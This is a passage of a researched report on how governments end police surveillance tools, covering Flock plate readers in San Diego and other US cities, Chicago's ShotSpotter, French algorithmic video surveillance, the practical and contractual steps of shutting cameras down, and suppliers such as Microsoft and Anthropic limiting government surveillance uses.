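The ordinance also gave the council a yearly chance to change or cancel its approvals. In November 2025, the Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the city stop using its Flock license plate readers. A week later, the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. In December, the council reviewed 54 policies for the police's surveillance tools and renewed 52 of them unanimously. It approved the streetlight cameras 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3, with one member absent, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council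 allows use of license plate reader technology*.

Police told the council that the readers had assisted more than 600 investigations since 2024 and led to more than 420 arrests. Even critics accepted that the technology was effective, though these counts cannot show how many cases police would have solved without it.

Opponents put more weight on a settings error that had let outside agencies search the city's records. Police chief Scott Wahl called it "an honest miss". Gloria said other California agencies had access for a brief period. KPBS later reported that the database had been open to federal and out-of-state agencies for months, while Wahl told KGTV that his auditors had caught the problem within two weeks. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which matters for a yearly review because council members have no records of their own and must rely on what the police tell them.

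### The failed attempt of June 2026

Four of the council's nine members then tried to end the Flock contract through the budget. Henry Foster III, Sean Elo-Rivera, Kent Lee and Vivian Moreno proposed spending the money, about $2.2 million, on libraries, recreation centres and the arts. The city had a deficit of $118 million, and the mayor's budget cut funding for all three. KGTV's *San Diego councilmembers propose cutting police surveillance cameras* reported at the time that the four members needed at least one more vote.

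Four San Diego council members voted to cancel the city's contract for Flock license plate readers but fell one vote short, according to KGTV's *San Diego City Council approves balanced budget*. During the debate, Raul Campillo called the choice between plate readers and families a false comparison and said the readers had caught people who had beaten families to death in his district. Marni von Wilpert said there would be consequences if the council removed the money. After the vote to cancel failed, the council unanimously adopted a budget that restored some library hours and kept the Flock funding, according to KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026).

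All four opponents of the cameras ended up voting for a budget that paid for them, because by the last stage a member can reject one contract only by rejecting the whole budget. Framing the debate as a choice between library hours and solved crimes probably hurt them too, because it left little room to discuss how the police use the cameras, the issue that later changed members' minds.

### A fifth vote and then a sixth

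In August 2026, two men sued the city, claiming the plate readers had led police to wrongly arrest them. In another lawsuit, a man says police shot him after a plate search misidentified him. No court has yet decided whether these claims are true.

Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the license plate readers several times, withdrew his support in October. He still credited them with solving hate crimes against gay and transgender people, but said many immigrants feared the federal government was using the cameras to find them. The police say they do not share the data with immigration agencies. Whitburn's argument did not depend on whether the police shared the data, because families who believe they do may stay home either way.

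Five members of San Diego's city council could withdraw authorisation for the city's Flock automated licence plate readers. A fifth member supported doing so, and the budget committee soon voted unanimously to turn the readers off. The mayor, Todd Gloria, could veto the council's decision. KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* reports that the council would then need a sixth vote to override him. Gloria said that removing the readers would be a serious mistake and that politicians should not make life easier for criminals.

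At that point the mayor and the other four members could have kept the cameras running against a majority of the council, because the authorisation continued by default. If it had expired each year unless the council renewed it, the same four members would have lost. Renewal would have taken five votes, and a mayor cannot use a veto to supply the fifth.

The sixth vote came after a reporter at the news site Voice of San Diego revealed that police had used the readers in an internal investigation. An officer had taken a woman's number from his notes on a domestic violence call and contacted her while on duty. Investigators suspected a sexual relationship and used the readers to track his car and hers, although nobody suspected her of a crime. The department confirmed that it had used the readers in at least six internal investigations, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove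 ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. Many officers were also angry, and their union disputed the chief's account of whether it had agreed to such searches.

Campillo, who had defended the readers in June, now demanded an immediate suspension and an audit. He still considered the readers a proven tool, but said his support had always depended on trust in the people running them. Von Wilpert called for a pause until the city had a stronger oversight policy. Gloria could no longer be sure a veto would survive, and on Friday 13 November he announced that he would not issue one.

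The San Diego City Council met on Monday 16 November, after moving the item forward from December. Members voted unanimously to withdraw authorisation for the plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw it for the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*. They renewed authorisation for dozens of other police technologies.

Council members changed their minds about how far they could trust the police with the plate readers, though nobody had produced new evidence that the readers failed to solve crimes. When Elo-Rivera asked Wahl, the police chief, why the council had not known that police could track people who were not suspects, Wahl said he did not know. The police still deny any misuse. If they are right, the case against them is arguably stronger, because their rules would then have allowed them to follow a crime victim's car,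 and the council would have approved those rules without realising what they allowed.

Elections may also have played a part. A reporter on KPBS said that Flock had become so unpopular that council members could not keep supporting it if they wanted a political career. In a council race that autumn, a supporter of one candidate sent leaflets linking the other candidate to Flock, although she had long opposed the company. Some of the hostility toward Flock came from abuses in other cities, for which San Diego's police were not responsible.

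### The police's case for keeping the cameras

By November the department said its 500 plate readers had helped solve 941 cases, make 706 arrests and recover 689 stolen vehicles. Officers had to enter a case number for each search, and the department checked the searches every week. It kept plate records for 30 days, while several neighbouring forces keep them for a year. Wahl argued that removing the readers would make crimes harder to solve without improving police staffing, calming fears about immigration enforcement or repairing the city's finances.

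His best example, which he gave to KGTV, was a burglary in the Rancho Peñasquitos area. The resident came home in time to see a vehicle leaving and wrote down its plate number. No plate reader had recorded the car near the house, but an officer searched the previous 30 days of sightings and found that it often passed through another part of the city. Officers spotted it there and returned $90,000 worth of property within a couple of hours.

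A watchlist alone could not have done this so quickly. The search worked because the city had stored weeks of journeys by a car that nobody was looking for at the time. A council that accepts Wahl's example must therefore also accept the storage of everyone else's journeys. This storage worries the people who want the cameras removed, and no safeguard could remove that worry without also preventing searches like this one.

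The November decision covers the technology, not just the company, so the police cannot replace Flock with another supplier's readers unless the council authorises them again. Reno, Nevada, by contrast, cancelled its contract with Flock and immediately moved to a competitor, Axon, whose system does essentially the same thing. San Diego's cameras, however, will stay up until the city and Flock agree on how to remove them.

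### Dallas: less money from the state, the same money from the city

The source of funding can matter more than the city council's opinion, as in Dallas, where the police decided to stop using hundreds of cameras without a council vote. In late August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to pause funding for Flock cameras. The Dallas police then announced that they would stop using 321 cameras on 15 September because the state grant for them was no longer available, according to KERA News' *Dallas Police Department to stop using more than 300 of its Flock* (2026). That was 47% of the city's 684 cameras, a total given in CBS News' *Dallas City Council rejects budget proposal to end Flock camera funding*.

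On 2 September, Adam Bazaldua proposed that the council cut the $1.5 million that paid for the other cameras and spend it on pavements, street lighting and help for people facing eviction. KERA News' *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras* (2026) reports that only two colleagues joined him in a non-binding vote two weeks before the final reading of the budget.

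Bazaldua objected to Dallas keeping plate-reader records for 365 days and sharing them with more than 50 agencies, rather than to plate readers themselves. He said he could more easily accept a comparable product that the city ran itself. Kathy Stewart replied that the answer to misuse was stronger safeguards. The police said the cameras had helped solve 14 murders that year. Cara Mendelsohn called the cameras the most important investigative tool she had seen. FOX 4's *Dallas City Council rejects proposal to end Flock camera funding* quotes her as saying she did not want the cut to become "Defund the Police 2.0".

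Bazaldua and Stewart might have agreed on a shorter storage period or a shorter list of outside agencies. But the amendment only let members vote on whether to pay for the cameras, so those who wanted tighter rules could not get them by voting either way. As in San Diego that June, the budget was a poor tool for people who mainly objected to how the police used the data.

### Chicago: who decides whether to sign

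Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, wanted to end the city's use of ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, but most of the city council wanted to keep them. Johnson had promised during his campaign to cancel the contract with the supplier, SoundThinking. On 13 February 2024, three days before the contract was due to expire, the city announced that it would not renew it and would stop using the system on 22 September (City of Chicago, 2024).

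Johnson negotiated a nine-month extension to cover the months in between, at a far higher rate than the city had been paying. He did not want to switch the system off just before the summer, when shootings usually rise and the city was hosting the Democratic National Convention.

On 1 April, the council's police and fire committee approved an order that would let each council member decide whether to keep the gunshot sensors in their own ward. The mayor could not remove them against that member's wishes unless the full council agreed. The police would also have to report how often alerts led to arrests or the recovery of shell casings and weapons. WBEZ reported that the supplier had helped to draft the order, and it obtained the police figures that members were using to support it.

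Those figures covered about six years. Officers took an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds to reach an incident with only a ShotSpotter alert, 10 minutes 11 seconds with both an alert and an emergency call, and 10 minutes 48 seconds with only a call. Supporters took this as proof that the sensors saved time. But among incidents with an alert, officers took two minutes longer when there was also a call, so the incidents must have differed in some other way. The fairest comparison may be between the two groups with a call, where officers arrived only 37 seconds sooner if there was also an alert.

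Supporters also pointed out that in Englewood, one of the most violent districts, police had received 17,775 alerts without an emergency call and 5,719 with one. They argued, correctly, that officers would never have known about the alerts without a call otherwise, but some of those alerts may not have been gunfire. A Northeastern University study found that ShotSpotter brought police to scenes faster and led them to seize more guns, but did not reduce shootings or help solve them.

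Johnson replied that the order had no "legal standing" and that the city could not sign contracts ward by ward. A council can usually stop a mayor from buying something by refusing to fund it. Making a mayor buy something is much harder, because the executive normally negotiates and signs contracts, and a council resolution supporting a contract does not put it into effect.

Mayor Johnson could also end Chicago's use of ShotSpotter by letting the contract expire, whereas his opponents needed a new contract to keep it. The city stopped using the system in September 2024. In San Diego, authorisation continued by default, so a mayor's veto would have kept a system running.

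### New Bedford: a request and then an ordinance

In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council and the police agreed that the city's Flock cameras should be off but disagreed about who should decide when to turn them back on. The city had adopted 20 of the cameras in late 2024 without announcing it. In August 2026 the police chief, Jason Thody, suspended their use after the local press reported that an officer was accused of using them to track her former girlfriend, according to CAI's *New Bedford Police Department stops use of Flock cameras, for now* (2026).

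The New Bedford City Council voted unanimously on 25 August to ask that the cameras be removed or covered until it could pass rules on their use. CAI's *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down* (2026) explains that the council could only ask because the authority rested with the chief, whom the mayor appoints. The chief could have switched the cameras back on the next morning.

The city council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance continuing a shutdown of Flock cameras, Lennon (2026) reported on 25 September in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*. Shane Burgo, a councillor, said he did not want a permanent ban but wanted "tangible" regulation in the coming months. According to CBS News' *2 New Bedford, Massachusetts police officers fired, accused of misusing Flock cameras*, he expected the mayor, Jon Mitchell, to veto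 the ban, but it had passed with enough votes to override a veto. By then, two police officers had been accused of misusing the cameras, the second as a result of a police audit, and the mayor dismissed both.

The ordinance was written as a ban but worked as a suspension. The cameras were already off and stayed off, but the people who wanted them back now had to negotiate. The mayor's side needed the council to agree on rules, and the Flock contract was due to expire on 12 November, so delay no longer helped them. Councillors like Brian Gomes, who voted for the temporary removal but did not want to lose a useful tool permanently, could support this more easily than a permanent ban.

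### France: an end date that parliament keeps moving

The French law that authorised algorithmic video surveillance also provides for its end. The software scans live camera footage for certain events, such as an abandoned bag or a sudden crowd movement, and alerts a human operator. This could help SNCF, the national railway company, which has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. The law forbids facial recognition, other biometric processing and automatic links to police files, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026).

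French authorities need a specific law to use algorithms to analyse camera images systematically. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled against the city of Nice because no law allowed this. French police therefore cannot continue under their general powers when an authorisation expires, whereas many American forces could.

The French parliament authorised a trial of AI surveillance software in *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023), a law that prepared for the Paris Olympics. The trial could run until 31 March 2025, and only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced serious risks. The prefect, the state's representative in each *département*, had to authorise each use and could end it early if the reasons for it no longer applied. This was much quicker than stopping the software through a vote in parliament.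 But prefects are also responsible for public order, which gives them a reason to keep it. In Paris, the police prefecture both issued authorisations and used the software. The other three users were two transport operators and the city of Cannes.

The law also required an independent evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) found that the software worked fairly well for detecting intrusions and monitoring the flow and density of people. It was unreliable for crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very poor at detecting fires or people who had fallen. The committee also had trouble measuring how many events the software missed.

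Officers made very few interventions because of an alert. The software helped less where many police were already present, so it was less useful during the Olympics, the event that had justified the law, than at other times. The committee described the software's practical value as limited but real. It found that the trial, as designed and run, did not infringe civil liberties, but that the public had too little information about it.

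The committee declined to recommend whether to end the trial, extend it or make the system permanent, because it considered this a political choice. A month later, *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report for the law committee of the Sénat (the upper house), concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The report gave several reasons to extend the trial, including unanimous praise from the system's users.

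This reasoning can extend a trial indefinitely. A short or badly organised trial produces unclear results, which supporters can then use to argue for more time. The 2023 law set an end date but, as in Los Angeles, no performance threshold for the software, so supporters could argue for an extension unless the trial clearly showed that the software did not work.

The sunset clause had some effect. In the 2025–26 session, at least six months after the original authorisation expired, the bill that extended the trial was still in a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. That bill, for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, moved the end date to 31 December 2027. Long before that date, the government asked for another extension, to the end of 2030.

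In May 2026 Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, co-author of the Senate report, accused the government of covertly making the system permanent. She listed the tasks at which it had failed and told Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez that he had always praised it anyway. Nuñez called it an indispensable tool that merely helps operators facing a wall of screens, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. The senators approved the extension, and it became law on 18 August.

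The new law also widened the trial from events to buildings and other public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigns against the technology, describes this as a strategy of small steps. Authorisations used to last a few weeks. Prefects can now grant them for up to three months and renew them for as long as the threat persists, which the group says could make them almost permanent. The Constitutional Council imposed the three-month limit, according to Clubic. The limit means that each site is reconsidered at least every three months, but by the same official who approved it.

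As of October, the interior minister had not published the list of buildings, and prefects cannot use the wider power until he does. La Quadrature du Net also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue. If it does not, parliament will have to rely largely on the users' own accounts when it decides in 2030, and those users were already in favour in 2025.

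## Carrying out a shutdown: power, software, contracts and stored data

When San Diego's council withdrew its authorisation for plate readers in November 2026, the cameras stayed on their poles. A vote or court order removes permission, but someone still has to cut the power, close the accounts and deal with the stored photographs. Often only the supplier can do some of this. In 2025 and 2026, several American cities ordered their cameras off, then found that some were still recording, had been reinstalled after removal or were still in use by the city's own police.

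### Seven layers to close

An agency can shut down one part of a surveillance system while the rest keeps working. For example, police who close their own accounts can no longer search for a car, but the cameras keep photographing it and other forces may still see the pictures.

| Layer | How to close it | What can continue if nothing else changes | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor power | Unplug, cover or remove the device | Searches of old records | Look for a cover, a cut cable or an empty pole |
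| Network link | Disconnect the device from the mobile or wired network | Recording to the device's own memory | Request the network operator's confirmation and the time of last contact |
| User accounts | Disable the agency's logins | Collection, and searches by others | Request the list of active accounts and the search log |
| Alert delivery | Disconnect the watchlists and stop the messages | Collection and manual searches | Compare alert counts before and after the stop |
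| Sharing | End other agencies' access, and the agency's access to theirs | The agency's use of its own data | Request the log of outside searches |
| Stored data | Delete it, or lock away what a case needs | New collection | Request a deletion record and have an auditor search for old sightings |
| Supplier's access | End maintenance access and any licence to use the data | Everything the agency itself can do | Read the contract, then have an independent auditor inspect the systems |

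A resident may learn little from looking at a camera. Many plate readers need no wiring. A 2021 purchasing document from Riverside County, California, describes a Flock subscription that includes the camera, solar panels, pole and mobile data connection. When police in Syracuse, New York, said they had unplugged their readers, the local news site Central Current asked what they had unplugged, since Flock advertises the cameras as wireless.

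Residents can also check a shutdown on Flock's public statistics pages, which count vehicles over the past 30 days. The count should reach zero 30 days after the last camera stops. If it is still above zero six weeks after a reported shutdown, a camera has been recording since then. However, Flock compiles these figures itself, and some are hard to interpret. The Evanston Police Department's *Transparency Portal* (2025) still listed six cameras in November 2025, almost three months after the Illinois city had ordered all of them off, but did not show whether they were recording.

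A city that stops sharing its own data may still be able to search other agencies' records. Evanston stopped contributing data on 26 August 2025, but its police could search other agencies' records for another month, according to the City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). Officials can check search logs to see whether outsiders still have access. Holmes (2026) reports in *Verona has waited months for Flock cameras to come down* that Beth Tucker Long, a council member in Verona, Wisconsin, found 974 searches tagged "federal" in the October 2025 log, although federal access had supposedly ended months earlier.

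An agency should decide which stored data to keep before it shuts a system down. A standard Flock Safety agreement makes the customer responsible for downloading anything it wants to keep beyond the usual 30 days, so the archive will be empty within a month after collection ends. This protects most drivers, but it can also destroy a photograph showing that a defendant's car was somewhere else, or evidence that an officer tracked a former partner. The agency should keep material for open cases, restrict access to it, and keep the search logs, even if it deletes everything else. Deletion is also hard to verify, because an auditor can miss a copy that still exists.

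The supplier may keep the right to use the data after all the cameras are removed. Under the contract Syracuse signed in 2023, Flock can use "anonymized" data indefinitely, including to train algorithms, according to Central Current. An expert group chosen by the mayor had advised against letting the company use the data for its own purposes. Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said its engineers might, for example, use such images to update the software when a state redesigns its plates. Johannes Himmelreich, a Syracuse University professor and member of the expert group, doubted that the images were truly anonymous, because the street in the background can reveal where a camera took them. A street corner alone reveals little about a driver, so the risk depends on whether Flock reliably removes the plate and the time, as it says it does.

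The company's standard terms of February 2026 are broader. *Terms and Conditions* (2026) gives Flock Safety a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use customer data, not just anonymised data, to support and improve its products. Stanley, of the ACLU, also objected that Flock had dropped a sentence promising not to sell the data. Flock replied that the sentence was redundant and that it neither owned nor sold customers' data. It restored an explicit promise in August.

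### San Diego's attempt in 2020

San Diego had trouble with several of these layers when it tried to turn off its first streetlight cameras. City officials had presented the network to the council in 2016 as a way to save energy and count traffic. Voice of San Diego, which later obtained the emails about the shutdown, reported that nobody publicly discussed the surveillance that thousands of cameras would make possible. By 2020 police were using the footage in investigations, and many residents wanted rules for its use.

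The contract to run the network expired that June, after the council had refused to fund it. City staff asked the supplier, Ubicquia, to turn everything off. On 1 July its chief executive, Ian Aaron, replied that he had deactivated the traffic and environmental sensors, which the city had originally advertised. But he said he would keep the cameras, which had caused the dispute, on for the police free of charge.

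Aaron said that the cameras had helped solve more than 380 violent crimes in two years. That figure was almost certainly too high. According to the police log, investigators had obtained footage at least 392 times since August 2018, but they had marked 29% of those requests as unhelpful, and some requests were for offences such as vandalism and illegal dumping. Mayor Kevin Faulconer nevertheless accepted the free service, and the cameras ran through the summer without a contract.

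On 9 September, staff withdrew a proposed four-year agreement with Ubicquia from a council committee's agenda. Faulconer ordered staff the same day to cut off access to the network. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that the council would not approve money without a surveillance ordinance, so he had no choice but to turn the cameras off until the council acted.

Turning the cameras off was harder than he made it sound. They shared a power supply with the streetlights, so cutting it would have left hundreds of lights dark. Staff had the telephone company AT&T disconnect the devices from the network, which stopped footage from reaching the cloud. Ubicquia then removed the city's login credentials and cut the software service that connected users to the devices. The cameras had no software switch. Aaron offered to write one, but pointed out that the city had no agreement with his company.

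The cameras still had power, so they kept recording to their own memory and deleting the footage after five days. On 14 September a city manager asked Ubicquia to reduce that period to zero. Aaron declined, saying he would be happy to help once the city paid for the previous fiscal year. The proposed agreement included $771,480 for that work.

Voice of San Diego found the following month that the cameras were still recording. The city stressed that the footage was encrypted and that only Ubicquia could decrypt it. Encryption protected residents from thieves and snooping officers, but it left access to the footage under the control of a company that was in a payment dispute with the city.

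Ubicquia's request for payment before it did more work was reasonable. The city had bought a network that it could not turn off by itself and had let the contract lapse, so it needed work that the company was no longer obliged to do. The police had lost access, as the mayor intended, but a resident under one of the lights could not have told the difference.

### Seven cities and Flock

Flock's cameras do not depend on streetlights, and the company can turn them off remotely, but the seven cities below had trouble completing a shutdown or proving that it was complete.

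| City | Who ordered the stop | What stayed on or came back | How it came to light | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston, Illinois | City and police, August 2025 | 15 cameras, which Flock removed and then reinstalled | The local paper questioned Flock about the cameras and odd portal data | City covered the cameras in September; Flock removed them in early 2026 |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Council, October 2025 | Two new cameras, installed in late November | Flock notified the city, and police disclosed it at a meeting on 9 December | City ended the contract and the two cameras came down |
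| Eugene, Oregon | City manager, at the council's request, October 2025 | One or two of 57 cameras | A resident checked the public statistics | Police ended the contract on 5 December; the cameras came down that month |
| Verona, Wisconsin | Council, which declined to renew in autumn 2025 | Three cameras, still up after the contract lapsed in December | City staff saw that nobody had removed them | City bagged them; removal was due to begin on 4 February 2026 |
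| Dayton, Ohio | City and police, May 2026 | 72 cameras on their poles, with conflicting accounts of whether they worked | Officials and residents raised doubts | City bagged them to await removal |
| Syracuse, New York | Council and mayor, March 2026 | Readers that the police kept using | A reporter asked whether they were on | Police unplugged them on 18 June |
| Grass Valley, California | Police chief, August 2026 | At least two cameras, replaced after police took them down | Residents saw a crew at work | Police disconnected them; Flock cancelled the work orders |

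In several of these cities, the cameras came back on because of routine maintenance. Flock monitors its equipment, and its software can generate a work order for a technician when a camera appears faulty. A camera that a city has switched off on purpose can look the same as a broken one.

Eugene's city manager, Sarah Medary, told the council in mid-October 2025 that she expected the license plate cameras to be off within 24 hours, according to KLCC's *Eugene formally pauses Automatic License Plate Reader camera use* (2025). On 3 December Ky Fireside, who campaigned against the cameras, noticed that the statistics page still showed nearly 8,500 vehicles in the past 30 days. The count had exceeded 500,000 before the pause (KLCC, 2025), so the new figure was less than 2% of the old one. A count that low fits a mistake involving one or two cameras far better than a secret decision to keep the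 network running.

Flock spokesperson Holly Beilin told Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025) that the company had turned off Eugene's cameras, but a separate "compute box" kept running maintenance software, which generated a repair order. The technician who carried out the order turned cameras back on. She said cities had rarely asked for a pause, so the company had no process for blocking such orders, and it had since added one. Beilin said two cameras had been reactivated, while police chief Chris Skinner knew of one. In *Eugene Police confirms Flock camera was turned on* (Wilk, 2025), Skinner says there was no sign that police had used the data.

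Eugene could have anticipated the problem. Neighbouring Springfield had announced on 8 November that one of its cameras had come on by mistake, although the city had never started using the cameras.

In Cambridge, two new cameras went up because of an old installation order. The City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) explains that the order should have been cancelled when the city deactivated its 16 cameras. Flock's representative said that nobody had been able to search data from the two new ones. Cambridge Day (2025) reports that city manager Yi-An Huang concluded that if the company could not keep track of its work orders, the city could not trust it to protect data.

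The process that Flock described in Eugene did not prevent the same kind of mistake in Grass Valley about nine months later. Police there took the cameras down themselves soon after announcing the end of the contract. According to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*, Flock said that it had not finished processing the cancellation, so its software treated the missing cameras as equipment failures and ordered replacements. Blocking repairs after a shutdown therefore works only if someone at the company has recorded the shutdown. The police had sent notice by email and certified mail and received no reply. TechSpot reports that, according to the department, Flock was following the contract's maintenance provisions despite the cancellation letter.

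In Evanston, Flock had removed 15 of the 18 fixed cameras by 8 September 2025, but it reinstalled all 15 about two weeks later. The city sent a cease-and-desist order and wrapped the cameras in black plastic. Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal* quotes Flock's assurance that the cameras were inactive, but the company did not answer the RoundTable's question about why it had put them back. Cambridge Day later described the episode as a "miscommunication". The cameras came down in early 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras*.

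Verona's mayor, Luke Diaz, told Holmes he thought Flock had left the cameras up deliberately. Techdirt's *Flock (Again!) Activates A Camera System*, an opinion piece, makes a similar accusation about Littleton, Massachusetts, where police found that Flock had restored power to cameras the town had voted to shut down. The maintenance explanations are more convincing where there are details to check, as in Eugene. But a company that earns money from working cameras has more reason to build a reliable repair process than a reliable way to stop repairs. As a result, cameras can end up running against a city's wishes without anybody planning it.

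### Who may touch the camera

A city that doesn't trust the remote switch can take the camera down, but the supplier usually owns the camera. Under its February terms, Flock keeps ownership of the hardware and promises to remove it within a "commercially reasonable" time, without specifying a number of days.

Emails in 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* show that Flock told the city of Verona not to remove the three cameras, and that one Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely. A work order then listed the cameras for maintenance instead of removal. Flock attributed the confusion to the council's decision to let the contract expire rather than cancel it early. That might explain why removal did not start before December, but not why the cameras were still up in February. Diaz was certain that the cameras had kept working after the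 contract ended, but he offered no data to show it.

404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reported that police in Dayton did not know whether the cameras were still active. According to Rogelberg (2026), *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags*, the city told the *Dayton Daily News* that all 72 had been inactive since the suspension and that the bags were there to reassure residents. A trash bag blocks a camera's view of license plates whether or not the software is off, and anyone walking past can see that the bag is in place.

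Officials in Eugene decided against covering the cameras. Skinner said that the cameras belonged to Flock and that covering them raised liability concerns. Medary told the council that a cover suggests the camera can stay longer (Lookout Eugene-Springfield, 2025). She asked for the cameras to be removed within days, and they were gone by the end of December (Hansen-White, 2026, *Junction City leaders will delay license plate camera decision*).

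Fireside told The Record that Eugene had no way of its own to control when the cameras were on (*Flock cameras remained active in two cities*). A city in that position has to ask the supplier to turn them off and trust that it has done so. Often that is enough. Mountain View, California, reported in *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026) that its cameras had been off for three weeks before the council ended the contract. In Flagstaff, police switched the cameras off at once and only their physical removal had to wait for a permit, according to Flagscanner's *City of Flagstaff provides update on removal of Flock safety cameras*. Nobody has counted how many shutdowns went this smoothly, and the ones that did attracted less attention.

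### Syracuse: a stop that police did not apply to themselves

The police were responsible for much of the delay in Syracuse. On 23 March 2026 the council voted to revoke Flock's permission to keep equipment on city property, and the mayor signed the ordinance three days later. Flock had until 26 May to remove its readers. The city reminded the company in April, but it left them in place.

On 9 June a Central Current reporter asked whether the readers were still working. Neither the city nor Flock would say until 18 June, when officers drove around unplugging them. The city then admitted to Central Current that the police had used the readers until that day, 87 days after the vote. Flock confirmed that the readers had stopped collecting images, but did not say when.

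A city spokesperson said nobody had expected the police to stop using the data while Flock removed its cameras. The department was waiting for replacement readers from Axon, a competitor, and officials had said they wanted to avoid a gap in coverage. This was a defensible reading of the ordinance, which covered Flock's equipment but not police searches. But councillors had acted out of concern for drivers' privacy, and the ordinance gave drivers no protection until somebody disconnected the readers. Bloomington, Indiana, recognised this problem and narrowed its officers' access to Flock data during its own transition, according to the city's announcement.

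### When the supplier stops the state

Suppliers can also use their control against a government's wishes. Flock can now suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of misuse, without first establishing a violation, as its chief legal officer explains in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026).

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company had found support for parts of the report in its own business records, which showed the ministry's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It had not opened the ministry's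 files, because it had promised its customers privacy.

Microsoft could close the accounts without anybody's permission, but it could not end the surveillance. It kept providing other services, including cybersecurity, and the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the August article. The unit could therefore keep its recordings after losing the supplier, whereas in San Diego the supplier had kept control of the footage after the city lost access.

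Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute with the US defence department over what its contract would allow. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement refusing to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that legality was too weak a limit, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life.

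The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal, and objected to a private company dictating how it could operate. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for some agencies, and the defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

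Both sides had a point about who should decide. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and a government that depends on one company's judgement has given up some control over its policy. But a company does not have to sell its product for every use that courts have not forbidden. A supplier's refusal protects people only until the government finds another supplier or builds the system itself.

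### Terms that would have prevented the failures

Agencies can settle most of these problems in the contract, before any cameras go up. They do not have to accept the vendor's standard terms. For example, the ACLU found that Boston's police had demanded changes to Flock's agreement.

The most useful clause would let the agency order a shutdown in writing and require the supplier to complete it within 24 hours. That period should start when the notice arrives, even if nobody at head office has read it. The same notice should cancel every repair and installation order and bar technicians from working on the cameras except to remove them. The supplier should then confirm when each device last recorded. A daily charge for any camera that keeps running would give the supplier a reason to connect its cancellation process to its maintenance software. These terms address what went wrong in Cambridge,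 Eugene and Grass Valley.

The agency also needs permission to cover or disconnect a camera immediately, and to take it down and store it if the supplier misses a deadline. A supplier can fairly object that untrained workers may damage its property, so the contract can require reasonable care and let the agency start by covering the camera. With such a clause, Verona and Dayton would not have had to guess what the law allowed.

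An agency should be able to turn off the camera in a multipurpose device and keep the device's other functions running. To do this with its streetlights, San Diego needed either a separate circuit or a software switch. It had neither, which a test before the city accepted the streetlights would have revealed. Similarly, an agency that buys several products from one company should be able to end one without losing the others. Berkeley PAB (2026), the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, warned that proposals before the city council would put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, video feeds and drones on Flock's platform.

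Payment disputes should not delay a stop. Ubicquia's claim may have been sound, but the contract could have required the company to stop recording first and pursue the money afterwards. An agency also needs a way to end its contract early. The termination clause in Flock's February terms covers causes such as an uncorrected breach, but not a customer's change of mind. In Texas, a Fort Bend County (2024) agreement lets the county leave without penalty if it does not budget enough money. Haley writes that Flock's August 2026 terms removed language that barred customers from using this kind of exit for a discretionary budget decision. The new terms do not change separately negotiated contracts, so some cities still have to check what they signed.

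The contract should set a date for deleting stored data, exempt data needed as evidence, and end the supplier's own licence to the data. The August terms clarify Flock's duty to delete data after termination. They also remove a clause that had let the company disclose confidential data to a government agency to address a risk of imminent harm. An agency should keep one read-only account for the logs after it closes the others, because otherwise it cannot check who searched the system during the shutdown.

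None of these clauses would have stopped the police in Syracuse from using readers that still worked. Stopping them required an instruction to the officers, with a date after which any search would break the rules.

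## Unplanned outages and working without the system

The people who order a shutdown can usually choose the day, but an outage starts without warning when a server or network link fails, and the staff on shift have to use whatever fallback procedure they have. Outages are therefore good evidence of what an agency can do without its system. Many of the best-documented outages happened at borders, where thousands of travellers noticed at once. Some of the systems involved did not use AI, so their outages show only how monitoring fails in general.

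### Failing open and failing closed

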